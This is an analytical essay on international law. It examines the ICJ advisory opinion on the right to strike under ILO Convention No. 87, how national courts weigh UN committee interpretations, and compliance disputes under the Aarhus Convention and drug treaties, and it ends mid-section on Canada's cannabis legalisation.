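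The leader of the workers' group on the Governing Body formally asked for a referral on 12 July 2023, and 36 governments backed the request (ILO, 2023). The letter proposed two questions. The first was whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The second was whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find that it does and, if so, to specify the right's scope, its limits and the conditions for a legitimate strike. The draft resolution still included the second question, but the Governing Body removed it before voting on 10 November 2023.

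Some participants later asked the Court to widen the question to cover the limits of the right and who may set them. The Court refused because the Governing Body had deliberately removed those issues from the question. One participant argued that the Court should give no opinion, because an opinion would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The Court replied that the ILO had tried for years to settle the matter by negotiation and that its Constitution provided for the referral. The judges thus considered what the Convention means but did not rule on the experts' authority to interpret it, which was half of the employers' complaint.

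*O Direito de Greve*, from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, counts 31 states and organisations that filed written statements and 22 delegations that spoke at the hearings in October 2025. Most supported the right. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it, arguing mainly that the word "strike" does not appear in the Convention.

Two other governments withdrew their written filings during the case and asked the Court not to publish them. The United Kingdom withdrew its written statement in October 2024 but still sent lawyers to the hearings. The United States, which belongs to the ILO but has not ratified the Convention, withdrew its statement and comments in September 2025. Both countries had changed governments since filing, which shows how quickly a state's position on an expert body's interpretation can change.

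### Text and purpose

The Court started from the rule that a treaty's silence on a subject does not by itself exclude it. It then read Articles 2, 3 and 10 together and gave "activities" its ordinary meaning, which covers any action taken to pursue an objective. A strike is a temporary stoppage or slowdown of work by which workers press a demand or a grievance, so it is "capable of falling within" the activities that Article 3 protects. Article 8 requires unions to respect the law of the land, and Article 9 lets states decide how far the Convention applies to soldiers and police, but neither excludes strikes.

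The Convention's purpose also supported this reading, because the preamble treats freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions, and strikes are one of the main tools workers have for that. The Court concluded that the ordinary meaning of the text, read in context and in light of its purpose, already indicated that the Convention protects the right to strike.

Judge Tomka dissented. According to UN News (2026), he thought the Convention protects the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organisations and not particular forms of collective economic action. That reading fits the list in Article 3, most of which concerns how a union runs itself. It fits Article 10 much less well, because an organisation that exists to defend its members' interests has to try to influence people outside it.

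Judge Cleveland, who had helped to draft General Comment 36 as a member of the Human Rights Committee, made the same point by remarking that "workers do not form organizations to play cards". Novitz and Hendy (2026) used the remark as the title of their article on the opinion. The weakness of the majority's argument is that "capable of falling within" would be true of almost anything a union does, so the conclusion depends heavily on the Convention's purpose.

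At this stage, the Court used the work of the ILO's supervisory bodies only for its definition of a strike, which it took from a compilation of decisions by the Committee on Freedom of Association. The definition did not affect the outcome, because nobody seriously disputed what a strike is.

### The route the objectors blocked

The Court next asked whether the parties' own conduct settled the treaty's meaning. Because they had made no later agreement on the point, the Court turned to their subsequent practice under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention. Like the International Law Commission, it did not count the supervisory bodies' statements as practice of the parties, so it looked at how governments had reacted to those statements.

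The Court found that "a significant majority" of the parties had accepted or endorsed the supervisory bodies' reading. But a number of others had challenged it over the years, and some had objected in the proceedings themselves. The Court treated this as decisive, because an interpreter cannot infer the parties' agreement from practice when they express conflicting positions. It did not count the objectors or say how many are needed to rule out agreement. Participants had also cited national strike laws and court decisions, but the Court thought these did not allow any conclusion. A country may permit strikes for reasons unrelated to an ILO convention.

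The objectors had thus blocked an authentic interpretation, but this did not help them much, because the Court later used the same majority's practice as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32. It wrote that the majority's view "must be taken into account" and that this view confirmed the result the Court had already reached.

The Court's main example was a 2015 statement in which the government members of the ILO Governing Body said that freedom of association "cannot be fully realized" without protecting a right to strike. In the passage the Court quoted, the governments linked the right to strike to freedom of association as an ILO principle but did not say outright that Convention No. 87 contains that right.

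### The route through the two covenants

The Court then turned to Article 31(3)(c), on other rules of international law that apply between the parties. No other treaty rule on strikes binds every party to Convention No. 87, but the Court held that a rule can count without binding them all if it expresses the parties' "common understanding" of the treaty.

The Court found that understanding in two 1966 treaties. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expressly protects the right to strike, within the limits of national law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Human Rights Committee monitors, protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes. Both treaties also provide that nothing in the relevant article authorises parties to Convention No. 87 to pass laws that prejudice the Convention's guarantees.

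The Court then worked through the states that might not share the understanding:

1. Only eight parties to Convention No. 87 have not joined the economic and social covenant, and only seven have not joined the other.
2. Four have joined neither. The Comoros told the Committee of Experts that its labour code recognises the right to strike, Cuba told the Committee on Freedom of Association that it had no law against striking, and Kiribati amended its strike legislation. Saint Lucia had never objected to the supervisory bodies' reading.
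3. Most reservations to the strike clause in the economic and social covenant concern public officials or essential services. Kuwait excluded the clause altogether, but it had not objected to the reading of Convention No. 87 either.
4. Of the four objectors in the case, Costa Rica and Switzerland had made no reservation to the covenant's article on trade unions and strikes. Japan's reservation did not exclude the right to strike as such, and Bangladesh had declared only that it would apply the article in line with its constitution and laws.

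On this basis the Court held that the covenants help establish a common understanding that freedom of association under Convention No. 87 includes the right to strike. The objectors' own treaty commitments therefore supported the interpretation they opposed.

This is hard to reconcile with the previous step. The Court had described practice under Article 31(3)(b) as a way to establish "a common understanding of the parties", and had held that clear opposition ruled it out. It then found a common understanding on the same point under the next subparagraph, although the same four states opposed it. In the Court's defence, a state that rejects a reading of one treaty may have accepted the same right in another. But the objectors could deny that Convention No. 87 contains a right to strike without denying that the right exists elsewhere. The difference matters in practice because Convention No.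 87 comes with the ILO's supervision and complaints procedures.

The judges argued more about this step than about the text. Julius Nippert and Simon Geiersbach set out the main positions in Völkerrechtsblog's *(Un)Common Understandings* (2026). Judge Tomka, dissenting, read "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) as all the parties, so a rule counts only if it binds all of them. Judge Hmoud, also dissenting, warned against binding states indirectly to rules they had not accepted.

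Judge Nolte voted with the majority and called its approach an "innovative statement". He agreed that consent need not be formal or explicit, but doubted that silence without any positive sign was enough to show it. He would have used the covenants under Article 32 instead. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (2026), on the same German blog, Sumedha Pradhan also approved of the outcome but criticised the Court's treatment of state consent.

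Saint Lucia, an island state of fewer than 200,000 people, is the hardest case. Tomka complained that "inaction is repeatedly elevated into affirmative consent". The International Law Commission's presumption against reading silence as acceptance gives him some support, and it fits a state that small fairly well.

Nippert and Geiersbach disagree, because they think that decades without an objection do matter and that treating Saint Lucia as a bystander in need of protection underrates it as a state. They still fault the Court for not explaining when silence amounts to acceptance.

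Some judges also criticized the Court's use of expert readings of the covenants. The article on association in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not mention strikes, so the Court relied on the Human Rights Committee, which has read the right into that article since 1999, and on a 2019 joint statement by the two covenants' committees. It did not explain at this point why their readings deserved weight. Judge Xue thought the Court had given them too much weight and had neglected the treaty texts. Judge Abraham called the reasoning circular because it rested on interpretations whose legal weight the Court had yet to establish. Judge Tomka described it as a "double-implication" because the Court inferred one unwritten right from another.

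The economic and social covenant partly answers them, because it expressly includes the right to strike and no committee has to find it there. But the right has its own clause, which could equally suggest that states wrote down a right to strike when they wanted one. The majority needed the Human Rights Committee's reading to show that the right is part of freedom of association itself. So the Court did not reach its result entirely without expert readings. It had not yet relied on the ILO bodies' reading as an authority, but it had relied on another committee's reading of a different treaty.

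### The drafting history

The employers' best evidence was the records of the 1947 and 1948 negotiations. Some participants asked the Court to give these records special importance because employers, workers and governments had negotiated the text together. The Court declined and treated them as an ordinary supplementary means of interpretation.

In 1947 the American Federation of Labor proposed that the ILO ask how far states protected the right to strike. The ILO's secretariat sent governments a narrower question, asking whether the treaty should state that recognising public officials' right to associate did not prejudge their right to strike. Most governments simply answered yes. The Netherlands added that the treaty should not deal with the right to strike in general, and Norway added that the two subjects must stay strictly separate. In its summary, the secretariat wrote that several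 governments had rightly stressed that the new treaty was about freedom of association and did not deal with strikes.

The Court found the records inconclusive on strikes in general because the discussion had focused on public officials. Julia Emtseva reports in *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that Tomka accused the majority of "cherry-picking" and thought the records left little doubt that the drafters never intended a right to strike. The secretariat's sentence favours his view because nothing in its wording confines it to officials.

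The Court could reply that a secretariat's summary is not an agreement among states and that few governments had addressed the general question. The Court had also found the text clear, so the drafting records could not override it. Emtseva worries that other courts could now settle on a reading of the text first and then declare any conflicting drafting records inconclusive.

### "Great weight" as a supplementary means

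Only then did the Court decide how much weight to give the ILO bodies' interpretation. Some participants had said it had no value, some had treated it as subsequent practice under Article 31, and others had placed it among the supplementary means of interpretation.

The Court acknowledged that the ILO bodies differ from the expert treaty bodies it had dealt with before, but thought they did a similar job of monitoring how states apply a convention. It therefore held that it "may" give their pronouncements "great weight" as a supplementary means of interpretation, but repeated that it need not follow them. In *Diallo*, it had written that it "should" give great weight to the Human Rights Committee. It found that the ILO bodies had come to agree on the right to strike over several decades, and that this confirmed its conclusion under Article 31.

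That classification resolves, at least for the ILO, a question the International Law Commission left open in 2018. It also means that an expert interpretation in that category cannot override a text the judges consider clear, even if they give it "great weight". Such an interpretation could decide a case in which the judges found the text ambiguous, but they did not find it ambiguous here.

Several judges objected to this part too, for different reasons. Judge Tladi, who voted with the majority, pointed out that the Court had often relied on such pronouncements without assigning them to an article of the Vienna Convention, and he thought it premature to start assigning them. Vice-President Sebutinde considered the text so clear that the Court did not need supplementary means of interpretation.

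Judge Bhandari accepted that the pronouncements deserved some weight but preferred "due weight" to "great weight". He argued that "great weight" came from human rights committees with a quasi-judicial role, whereas the ILO's bodies work within a structure of governments, employers and workers. He would have judged each pronouncement by the character and expertise of the body and the degree of consensus behind it. His description fits the Committee on Freedom of Association, whose members come from the three groups, better than the Committee of Experts, whose members serve as individuals, although the tripartite Governing Body appoints them. His test still has the advantage of taking into account how good a particular reading is, which the majority hardly did.

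According to Emtseva, Tomka objected that the Committee of Experts had never interpreted treaties rigorously, and that a reading so "repeatedly and persistently contested" could not become authoritative guidance. He also argued that by giving great weight to the Committee's reading, the Court implied that the Committee had the authority to produce it, and so answered the question the Governing Body had removed.

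The majority can say that a court may give weight to an interpretation without accepting that its author has the power to decide the question. This defence works in law, but the employers had claimed that the Committee should not interpret conventions at all, and that claim is harder to make now that the Court has treated the Committee's interpretations as useful. The Court considered how consistent the ILO bodies had been, but not how many governments they had failed to persuade, and it did not discuss whether objections from states and employers should reduce an interpretation's weight.

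The experts' work also mattered in ways that "great weight" does not cover. To identify the parties' practice, the Court examined how governments had reacted to the supervisory bodies, and when it considered Saint Lucia, it asked whether that state had objected to them. The experts had spent decades telling governments what the Convention meant, and without those statements there would have been much less for a majority to endorse or a minority to reject.

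### What the opinion left to the ILO

Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the ILO's members have an unusual reason to treat this one as final, because their Constitution sends such disputes to the Court "for decision". Resisting the opinion would be awkward for the employers, who argued in 2013 that the Court was the proper authority. Paul van der Heijden, a specialist in international labour law, told the Associated Press that the opinion "is important when you go to court".

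The Court left much of the dispute undecided, stating that its conclusion "does not entail any determination on the precise content, scope or conditions" of the right to strike. At the hearings, Roberto Suárez Santos, for the International Organisation of Employers, had said that national rules on strikes vary widely, for example on whether emergency services may strike, and that reading an abstract right into the Convention could not resolve those differences (The Standard, *Top UN court to rule on right to strike*).

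The opinion does not settle those differences. A government can accept that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike and still reject what the Committee of Experts writes about notice periods, cooling-off periods or essential services. Emtseva expects the employers to use this gap to continue the dispute, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Winning the Right, Losing the Protection?* (2026) similarly criticises the consequences of leaving the right undefined. The counterargument is that the Court was asked one short question and had no agreed standard for the details.

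The Governing Body could send the Court the second question it dropped in 2023. It could also propose rules for a tribunal on interpretation under Article 37(2) of the ILO Constitution. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty* (2026) reported in May that the ILO expected the Governing Body to consider the matter and any follow-up at its November session.

The opinion bears most directly on the Committee on Standards, which has avoided the right to strike since 2012. It stopped work that year because employers and workers could not agree on which cases to discuss. The two sides still have to agree on the list, so the employers may be able to keep strike cases off it even though they have lost the argument about what the Convention means.

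## Do national courts follow expert readings that their governments reject?

Few disputes over a UN expert committee's interpretation reach the International Court of Justice, so someone who wants to use an interpretation against a government usually has to go to a national court. That court applies its own country's law and decides for itself how much weight to give the committee's opinion. British judges have called one committee's interpretation worthless, German judges have considered another's and given reasons for rejecting it, and Spanish judges have ordered the state to pay compensation because of a third committee's decision.

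### Britain: a reading of "no value"

Ronald Jones sued Saudi Arabia's interior ministry in London, alleging that its officers had tortured him for 67 days in 2001. Three other men sued four Saudi officials over similar allegations. Saudi Arabia denied the claims and relied on state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not try another state. The State Immunity Act 1978 lists exceptions to that rule, but none covers torture abroad.

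The claimants argued that the international ban on torture overrides immunity. They relied partly on an expert reading of Article 14 of the UN Convention against Torture, which requires each party to ensure that torture victims can obtain compensation. The article does not specify whether this includes people tortured in other countries. Canada had told the UN Committee against Torture that the article does not cover them, and in July 2005 the Committee recommended that Canada review its position and provide compensation through its civil courts to "all victims of torture". The British government intervened in support of Saudi Arabia's legal arguments.

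In *Jones v. Ministry of Interior for the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2006), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dismissed the claims. Lord Bingham called the legal authority of the Committee's recommendation "slight", noting that the Committee is not a court or an exclusively legal body and had offered no analysis of Article 14. Lord Hoffmann went further and wrote that he regarded the recommendation "as having no value" as an interpretation of the article. The nearest thing to an argument he could find in the Committee's records was a member's remark that immunity already had an exception for business deals, so it was unclear why it could not have one for torture. He answered that international law recognised the first exception and not the second, and that the Committee "has no legislative powers".

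The criticism of the Committee's reasoning is fair, because a bare recommendation gives a judge no reasoning to assess. The objection that the Committee is not a court is weaker, because it would apply equally to a well-argued interpretation. The judges also had evidence of the parties' views. The United States had declared on ratification that Article 14 covers only torture in territory under a party's own jurisdiction, and no party had objected. New Zealand and Germany had expressed similar views.

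Even a persuasive reading might not have helped Jones, because the judges would still have had to read an exception into an Act they considered clear. In a 2012 general comment, the Committee against Torture stated its position that Article 14 is not limited to victims harmed in a party's own territory. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights upheld the British outcome.

### The United States: a treaty that courts cannot enforce directly

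When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, the Senate declared that its main articles were not self-executing, which means courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to give them effect. The Supreme Court relied on this in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) when it wrote that the Covenant did not itself create obligations enforceable in the federal courts. American courts therefore seldom have to decide whether the Human Rights Committee's interpretations are correct.

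The dispute over General Comment 24 reached American courts in the cases of prisoners sentenced to death for crimes they committed as minors. Napoleon Beazley, who was on death row in Texas for a murder he committed at 17, cited the Committee in arguing that the U.S. reservation on juvenile executions was invalid. A federal appeals court rejected his argument in 2001, and Texas executed him in May 2002.

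American judges have been more willing to use the Committee's views when they support the government. In *United States v. Duarte-Acero*, a Colombian who had served a sentence at home for trying to kill two American drug agents argued that the Covenant's rule against double jeopardy barred a second trial in Florida. The federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled against him in 2000. For guidance, it drew on a Committee decision in an Italian case, which held that the rule applies only to repeated trials within one country. That reading supported the U.S. government's position, so the court did not have to choose between the two.

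### Germany: a duty to consider

German law denied the vote to people whose guardian looked after all their affairs, and to offenders confined in psychiatric hospitals because they were not criminally responsible. The first rule alone excluded 81,220 people from the 2013 federal election. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reads its convention as forbidding any exclusion from voting based on a lack of decision-making ability. Eight of the people affected complained to the constitutional court about the 2013 election. In 2015, while their case was pending, the committee told Germany that both rules breached the convention.

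The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) held that statements by treaty bodies have "significant weight" but do not bind national or international courts. A German court interpreting national law should address a committee's view but does not have to endorse it. The judges then gave four reasons for not endorsing this one:

- Only a clear minority of the convention's parties let everyone vote without any distinction.
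- The Human Rights Committee had said in 2013 that objective and reasonable exclusions are allowed, even taking the disability convention into account, and the disability committee had not addressed this.
- The disability committee had also said nothing about declarations by France and Romania that such exclusions are permissible under certain conditions.
- Above all, it had not taken enough account of Article 12(4) of the convention, which requires measures affecting a person's legal capacity to be proportionate, as short as possible and regularly reviewed.

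The last reason is the strongest, because the safeguards in Article 12(4) suggest that the parties expected some restrictions on legal capacity to continue. The committee answers that Article 12(4) protects people while they exercise their legal capacity and gives no basis for taking it away. The first reason is weaker, because the convention was meant to change how countries treat disabled people. The number of old exclusions still in force may therefore show slow compliance more than a shared view of what the treaty means.

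The second reason shows why courts cannot always defer to expert bodies. When two committees disagree, a court cannot defer to both. The German judges called the Human Rights Committee's reading plausible and used it as an argument against the other committee's reading.

The eight complainants still won. The judges struck down both exclusions under the German constitution because the rules did not sensibly identify the people who are unable to make a choice at an election. For instance, whether someone had a guardian could depend on whether a relative was available to help, so two people with the same disability could be treated differently. The court struck down the rules that the disability committee had criticised, but it rejected the committee's interpretation.

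Sinha and Talmon (2020), in *Unconvincing and non-binding*, find no fault with the court's approach. They argue that Germany agreed to take part in the committee's procedures in good faith, so it may not simply ignore the committee's readings. In their view, the judges met this duty by setting out the weaknesses in the committee's reasoning and offering a full alternative. They add that the committee should now engage with the court's interpretation in turn.

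### Spain: "binding/obligatory"

Ángela González Carreño left a violent husband and, by her account, filed 47 complaints against him. In 2002 a Spanish court allowed him unsupervised visits with their daughter, and in April 2003 he murdered her during one of them. González Carreño claimed compensation from the state for the failings of the justice system. The government refused, the courts upheld the refusal, and in 2011 the Constitutional Court declined to hear her case.

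Her lawyers first drafted a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights but found that they had missed its six-month deadline, according to Serón Arizmendi's *El arte de la litigación estratégica* (2025). They went instead to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women, which hears individual complaints under an optional protocol that Spain has ratified. In 2014 the Committee found that Spain had violated the rights of both mother and daughter, and recommended compensation in proportion to the harm.

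The missed deadline made her task harder because Spanish law has had a procedure since 2015 for giving effect to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but has none for the views of UN committees. González Carreño asked the authorities to reopen the original refusal, without success. She also filed a new claim for about €1.26 million, based on the Committee's decision. The government did not answer it, and a lower court dismissed it because no procedure existed for enforcing the Committee's recommendations.

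Before Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, the government made arguments much like those that states had made against General Comment 24. It wrote that the Committee is not a court, that it was created to examine progress, and that the protocol lets it issue only "views" and "recommendations". It argued that Article 29 of the convention, which sends disputes between states to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, gives the Committee no power to interpret the rights. It also argued that allowing the claim would let a committee overturn final judgments. The public prosecutor added that a committee's opinion, issued years after the harm, could serve as evidence but not as the basis for a new claim.

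In July 2018 the Tribunal Supremo ruled for González Carreño and ordered the state to pay her €600,000. It accepted that the convention had not created a higher court above Spain's own and that neither treaty makes the Committee's decisions directly enforceable. But it wrote that these decisions are undoubtedly "binding/obligatory" (*vinculante/obligatorio*) for a state that has accepted both treaties. It gave several reasons:

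1. Article 24 of the convention commits the parties to take all necessary measures to realise the rights in it.
2. Spain had accepted the Committee's competence and taken full part in a regulated procedure with safeguards.
3. Ratified treaties are part of Spanish law, ranking above statutes and below the constitution.
4. The constitution requires judges to interpret fundamental rights in line with human rights treaties.

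The judges concluded that the Committee's finding could and should be a decisive element in showing that Spain had violated her constitutional rights. The finding could therefore support a claim for compensation, even though it was not enforceable like a judgment.

The judges' reasoning is weakest where they call the Committee's decision "binding". Article 24 obliges Spain to realise the convention's rights, but it does not say that the Committee decides when Spain has failed to do so. Under the protocol, the state need only give the Committee's views "due consideration" and reply within six months. The judges could have reached the same result by finding that Spain had given the decision no real consideration, which was hard to deny after the government had left her claim unanswered.

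Escobar Hernández, a member of the International Law Commission, notes that the 2018 judgment was the first in which the Spanish court recognised effects in national law for a decision of this Committee. Añón Roig and Olea Ferreras (2024), in *La reforma de la Ley de tratados como respuesta legislativa*, analysed five Supreme Court judgments from 2018 to 2023, concerning four UN committees, and describe the case law as not uniform. In all five, the court found that Spain had no specific procedure for responding to the committees' decisions, and in the latest ones it called for the legislature to create one. According to their article, the committees' decisions still lack the effects of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and do not entitle anyone to have a final judgment reviewed.

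### What the studies can measure

The best-known survey is the International Law Association's 2004 report on the impact of the UN committees' findings. The Association is a private body of international lawyers, separate from the UN's International Law Commission. Its human rights committee collected judgments from many countries and concluded that national courts had generally refused to treat the UN committees' readings as binding, but that most had accepted them as deserving considerable weight. The German judgment fits that description well, while *Jones* and the 2018 Spanish judgment depart from it in opposite directions.

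The report can show how judges write about the committees when they mention them, but not how often they mention them. A collection of judgments that cite committees leaves out cases in which a lawyer raised an expert reading and the judge ignored it, and cases in which nobody thought to raise one. It also overrepresents countries that publish their judgments in widely read languages. "Most courts" in the report therefore means most of the courts that discussed the question, and these are probably more receptive to expert readings than courts in general.

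Later research suggests that silence is common. Añón Roig and Olea Ferreras write that most countries have no channel for receiving the committees' decisions, which they attribute more to passivity, chiefly among legislators, than to rejection. Jasper Krommendijk's 2015 study of the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland found that concluding observations mostly had little effect unless people inside the country took them up. His study was mainly about policy, but the same is plausible for courts, since judges depend on what lawyers put before them. Women's Link Worldwide supported González Carreño and chose her case with wider reform in mind. Three wealthy democracies and one country's supreme court are a narrow basis for conclusions about other countries.

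### What moves a court

| Court | What the committee had issued | Place of the treaty in national law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 2006 | A recommendation to Canada | A clear statute pointed the other way | Reading given little or no weight |
| U.S. federal appeals court, *Beazley*, 2001 | A general comment and findings on the United States | Not self-executing | Reading rejected |
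| Federal Constitutional Court, 2019 | A general comment, findings on Germany and a decision on another country | Helps to interpret the constitution | Reading rejected with reasons; complainants won anyway |
| Tribunal Supremo, 2018 | A decision on the claimant's own complaint | Part of national law, above statutes | Decision treated as decisive |

A treaty's rank in national law seems to matter most, since it determines whether judges need an opinion on the treaty at all, but it does not explain everything. The Spanish government won earlier cases under the same constitutional rules on treaties, and in 2018 it could cite Supreme Court rulings in its favour from 2001, 2002 and 2011 on the Human Rights Committee's decisions. The high rank of treaties allowed Spanish judges to rely on a committee but did not oblige them to.

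The kind of document probably matters too. González Carreño had a finding on her own case, made after Spain had a chance to defend itself and under a protocol that requires a response, whereas Jones had a recommendation to a different country. The German judges treated the disability committee's general comment no differently from its decision on an individual complaint, but that complaint was against Hungary, so Germany had not taken part in it. No court in this group had to weigh a general comment against a decision involving the same state, and the effect of the kind of document is hard to separate from the effect of the treaty's rank.

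Good reasoning does not reliably persuade national courts to follow a committee. The lack of it counted against the Committee against Torture in *Jones*, but the German judges examined the disability committee's argument and still rejected it. The Spanish judges, who went furthest in following a committee, relied on its status and procedure. They also had the easiest remedy to grant, a payment to one person, whereas Jones was asking the judges to allow lawsuits against foreign governments in English courts.

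The Spanish judges, who were dealing with a finding against Spain alone, gave little weight to their own government's objection. The British and German judges gave more weight to objections from other countries, because these suggested that the parties had never shared the committee's reading. A government that disputes an expert reading therefore has a better chance in its own courts if it can show that other parties dispute it too.

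## How do expert bodies with stronger powers fare when a state refuses their reading?

The Human Rights Committee can publish its reading of the Covenant, but it cannot penalize a government that rejects it. Some other treaties give their experts more power. The parties to the Aarhus Convention, on environmental rights, decide whether to adopt their experts' findings as their own. The experts on the continental shelf can give a coastal state a final limit to its seabed, which the state wants. The International Narcotics Control Board has the harshest sanction, a recommendation that other countries stop trading medicines such as morphine with a state, but it has had the least success.

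### The Aarhus Convention: findings that the parties endorse

The 1998 Aarhus Convention gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge breaches of environmental law. The public can complain to the Convention's Compliance Committee, whose nine members serve in a personal capacity.

The Compliance Committee's findings are not binding when it issues them. It sends them to the Meeting of the Parties, which takes place every four years and can endorse them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) describes an endorsed finding as an official interpretation that binds all the parties. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg instead treat endorsement as the parties' consensus on how to interpret the treaty, which would make the finding an authentic interpretation under Article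 31(3) of the Vienna Convention. Their more cautious account is easier to defend, because an authentic interpretation is not automatically binding.

The most serious test of this system came from the European Union, which is a party alongside its member states. In 2008 the environmental law group ClientEarth complained that the public could hardly ever challenge the EU's own environmental decisions. The EU's Court of Justice generally lets people challenge a measure addressed to someone else only if it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. Pollution tends to affect many people in the same way, so almost nobody qualifies. The EU's 2006 Aarhus Regulation let environmental groups ask an EU institution to review its own decision, but only if the decision dealt with an individual case.

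In March 2017 the Compliance Committee found that the EU was breaching the access-to-justice provisions in Article 9(3) and (4) of the Convention. It blamed both the Aarhus Regulation and the case law of the Court of Justice.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the EU to reject the findings. The member governments, meeting in the Council, unanimously chose a softer position. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2017) instructed the EU's negotiators to accept the Meeting's draft decision only with these changes:

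- the parties would "take note of" the finding instead of endorsing it;
- they would recommend that the EU "consider" the proposed measures;
- they would drop the recommendations concerning the Court of Justice.

The European Commission understood that the EU would vote against the decision if the other parties refused these amendments, according to a statement that the Council of the European Union circulated a few days later.

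The governments' main argument was the separation of powers. The Council cannot give instructions to the Court of Justice, so they thought the EU could not accept recommendations about the Court's case law. This is a real constraint inside the EU but a weak defence against other parties, because every government with independent courts could make the same argument, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not let a party use its internal law to justify a breach. The European Commission had a better argument, that people can also challenge EU measures through national courts, which may or must refer questions to the Court of Justice, but the Compliance Committee had not thought this sufficient.

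At the meeting in Budva, Montenegro, in September 2017, no other party supported the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Sixth session of the Meeting of the Parties (MOP 6)* (2017) records that the EU "was severely criticised" for not endorsing the finding. ClientEarth pointed out that no state had rejected a Compliance Committee finding since the committee was created in 2002. The parties then agreed unanimously to postpone the matter until 2021.

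The EU had enough votes to block endorsement, which requires three quarters of the votes cast if the parties cannot reach consensus. By the European Commission's 2025 count, the EU has 27 of 48 votes, and in 2017 it had one more because the United Kingdom was still a member. But the EU could not make the other parties accept "take note" either, so the finding stayed on the agenda unchanged.

The EU amended its rules over the next four years. In 2018 the Council asked the European Commission to study the options and, if appropriate, propose an amendment to the Aarhus Regulation, which the Commission did in October 2020 (IEU Monitoring (2021)). The Compliance Committee gave written advice on how to carry out its findings. The amended regulation, published ten days before the 2021 meeting opened, lets environmental groups request a review of general measures as well as individual decisions.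 Other members of the public can also do so under certain conditions, for example if 4,000 people from at least five member states support the request.

With the new law in place, the EU told the meeting that it could endorse the findings and called the solution "something which is worth celebrating" (Council of the European Union's *Aarhus Convention and PRTR Protocol* (2021)). The parties endorsed the findings, concluded that the EU had taken all necessary steps and closed the case.

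The experts won on substance, although the EU stressed that the new procedure would supplement its system of legal remedies and not "replace or correct" it. The EU could comply by changing a law it controlled, without the Court of Justice having to change its case law, which the governments had said they could not order it to do. The EU also had a political reason to comply, since it presents itself as a supporter of the Convention and was asking other parties to act against Belarus at the same meeting.

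A second dispute followed much the same course. In March 2021 the Compliance Committee found that the public also needed a way to challenge the European Commission's decisions on state aid (government subsidies to companies). The EU was willing only to "acknowledge" the concerns, and the parties postponed their decision on the finding to 2025. In May 2025 the European Commission introduced a review procedure for state aid, and the Compliance Committee concluded in a draft report that the EU had done what the Committee asked.

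### Where endorsement has not been enough

Belarus dissolved an environmental group, Ecohome, that had brought complaints to the Compliance Committee. In 2021 the parties voted by a three-quarters majority to suspend Belarus's special rights and privileges under the Convention unless it reversed the dissolution. The Council of the European Union noted that this was the first formal vote on a compliance decision in the Convention's history. Belarus did not reinstate the group, and Belarus left the Convention in 2022. The experts could then no longer hear complaints about later events, as happened when Trinidad and Tobago left the Optional Protocol.

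Bulgaria has remained a party and continued to disagree. The Meeting of the Parties issued it a formal caution in 2017 over access to the courts for people who want to challenge land-use plans and building permits. A draft decision for the 2025 meeting, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States*, would keep the caution in place after eight years because Bulgaria still maintained that the Convention did not require the changes. Under the draft, Bulgaria could also face a second caution from 2028.

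In October 2025, the Compliance Committee found that the United Kingdom had breached the Aarhus Convention over public participation in preparing the bill on its withdrawal from the EU. The UK challenged the procedure itself the next month. The Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that the British government first wanted to postpone endorsement of the findings on every party for four years.

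Accounts of the EU's role differ. According to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, the EU supported the British until members of the Compliance Committee objected. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) presents the EU as proposing to delay only the findings adopted shortly before the meeting, because the parties had not had time to assess them. Áine Ryall, the committee's chair, told the parties: "We have played by your rules."

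The parties postponed only the decision on the UK, but the UK also reserved its position on any new interpretation of its obligations arising from the decisions on other countries. If endorsement counts as authentic interpretation because all the parties agree, a clear reservation by one of them weakens the claim that they do, even in decisions about other countries. The same problem would arise if the parties endorsed a finding by a three-quarters vote, because the losing side could say that the Meeting had adopted a decision without the parties agreeing on a meaning.

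Endorsement also makes the experts depend on the governments they judge. In 2025 the European Commission nominated one of its own legal staff to the Compliance Committee and withdrew the nomination only after the chair, Norway and Switzerland objected. The secretariat reported that it had about $20,000 available for 2026. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore try to change the membership, timetable or budget of the body that produced it.

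### The International Narcotics Control Board: a sanction it has not used

The International Narcotics Control Board monitors the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which nearly every state has joined. Its 13 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 governments, elects them. Article 4(c) requires parties to limit the production, trade, use and possession of drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". The Convention lists cannabis among these drugs.

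Uruguay legalised cannabis for non-medical use in 2013 and Canada in 2018. Many U.S. states have also done so, although U.S. federal law still prohibits it. Malta, Luxembourg and Germany later allowed adults to grow it at home. In its report for 2017, the Board wrote that measures permitting non-medical use are "in clear violation" of Article 4(c) and of Article 36, on criminal penalties, according to Ganjapreneur's *UN Report Calls Out Nations for Cannabis Legalization*. It again concluded in its report for 2022 that legalisation breaches the Convention (UN Information Service (2023)).

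The Board has a strong textual case, since "exclusively" leaves little room for recreational sales. Canada accepted this reading but legalised them anyway. Its foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, told a Senate committee in 2018 that legalisation would contravene some of Canada's treaty obligations.

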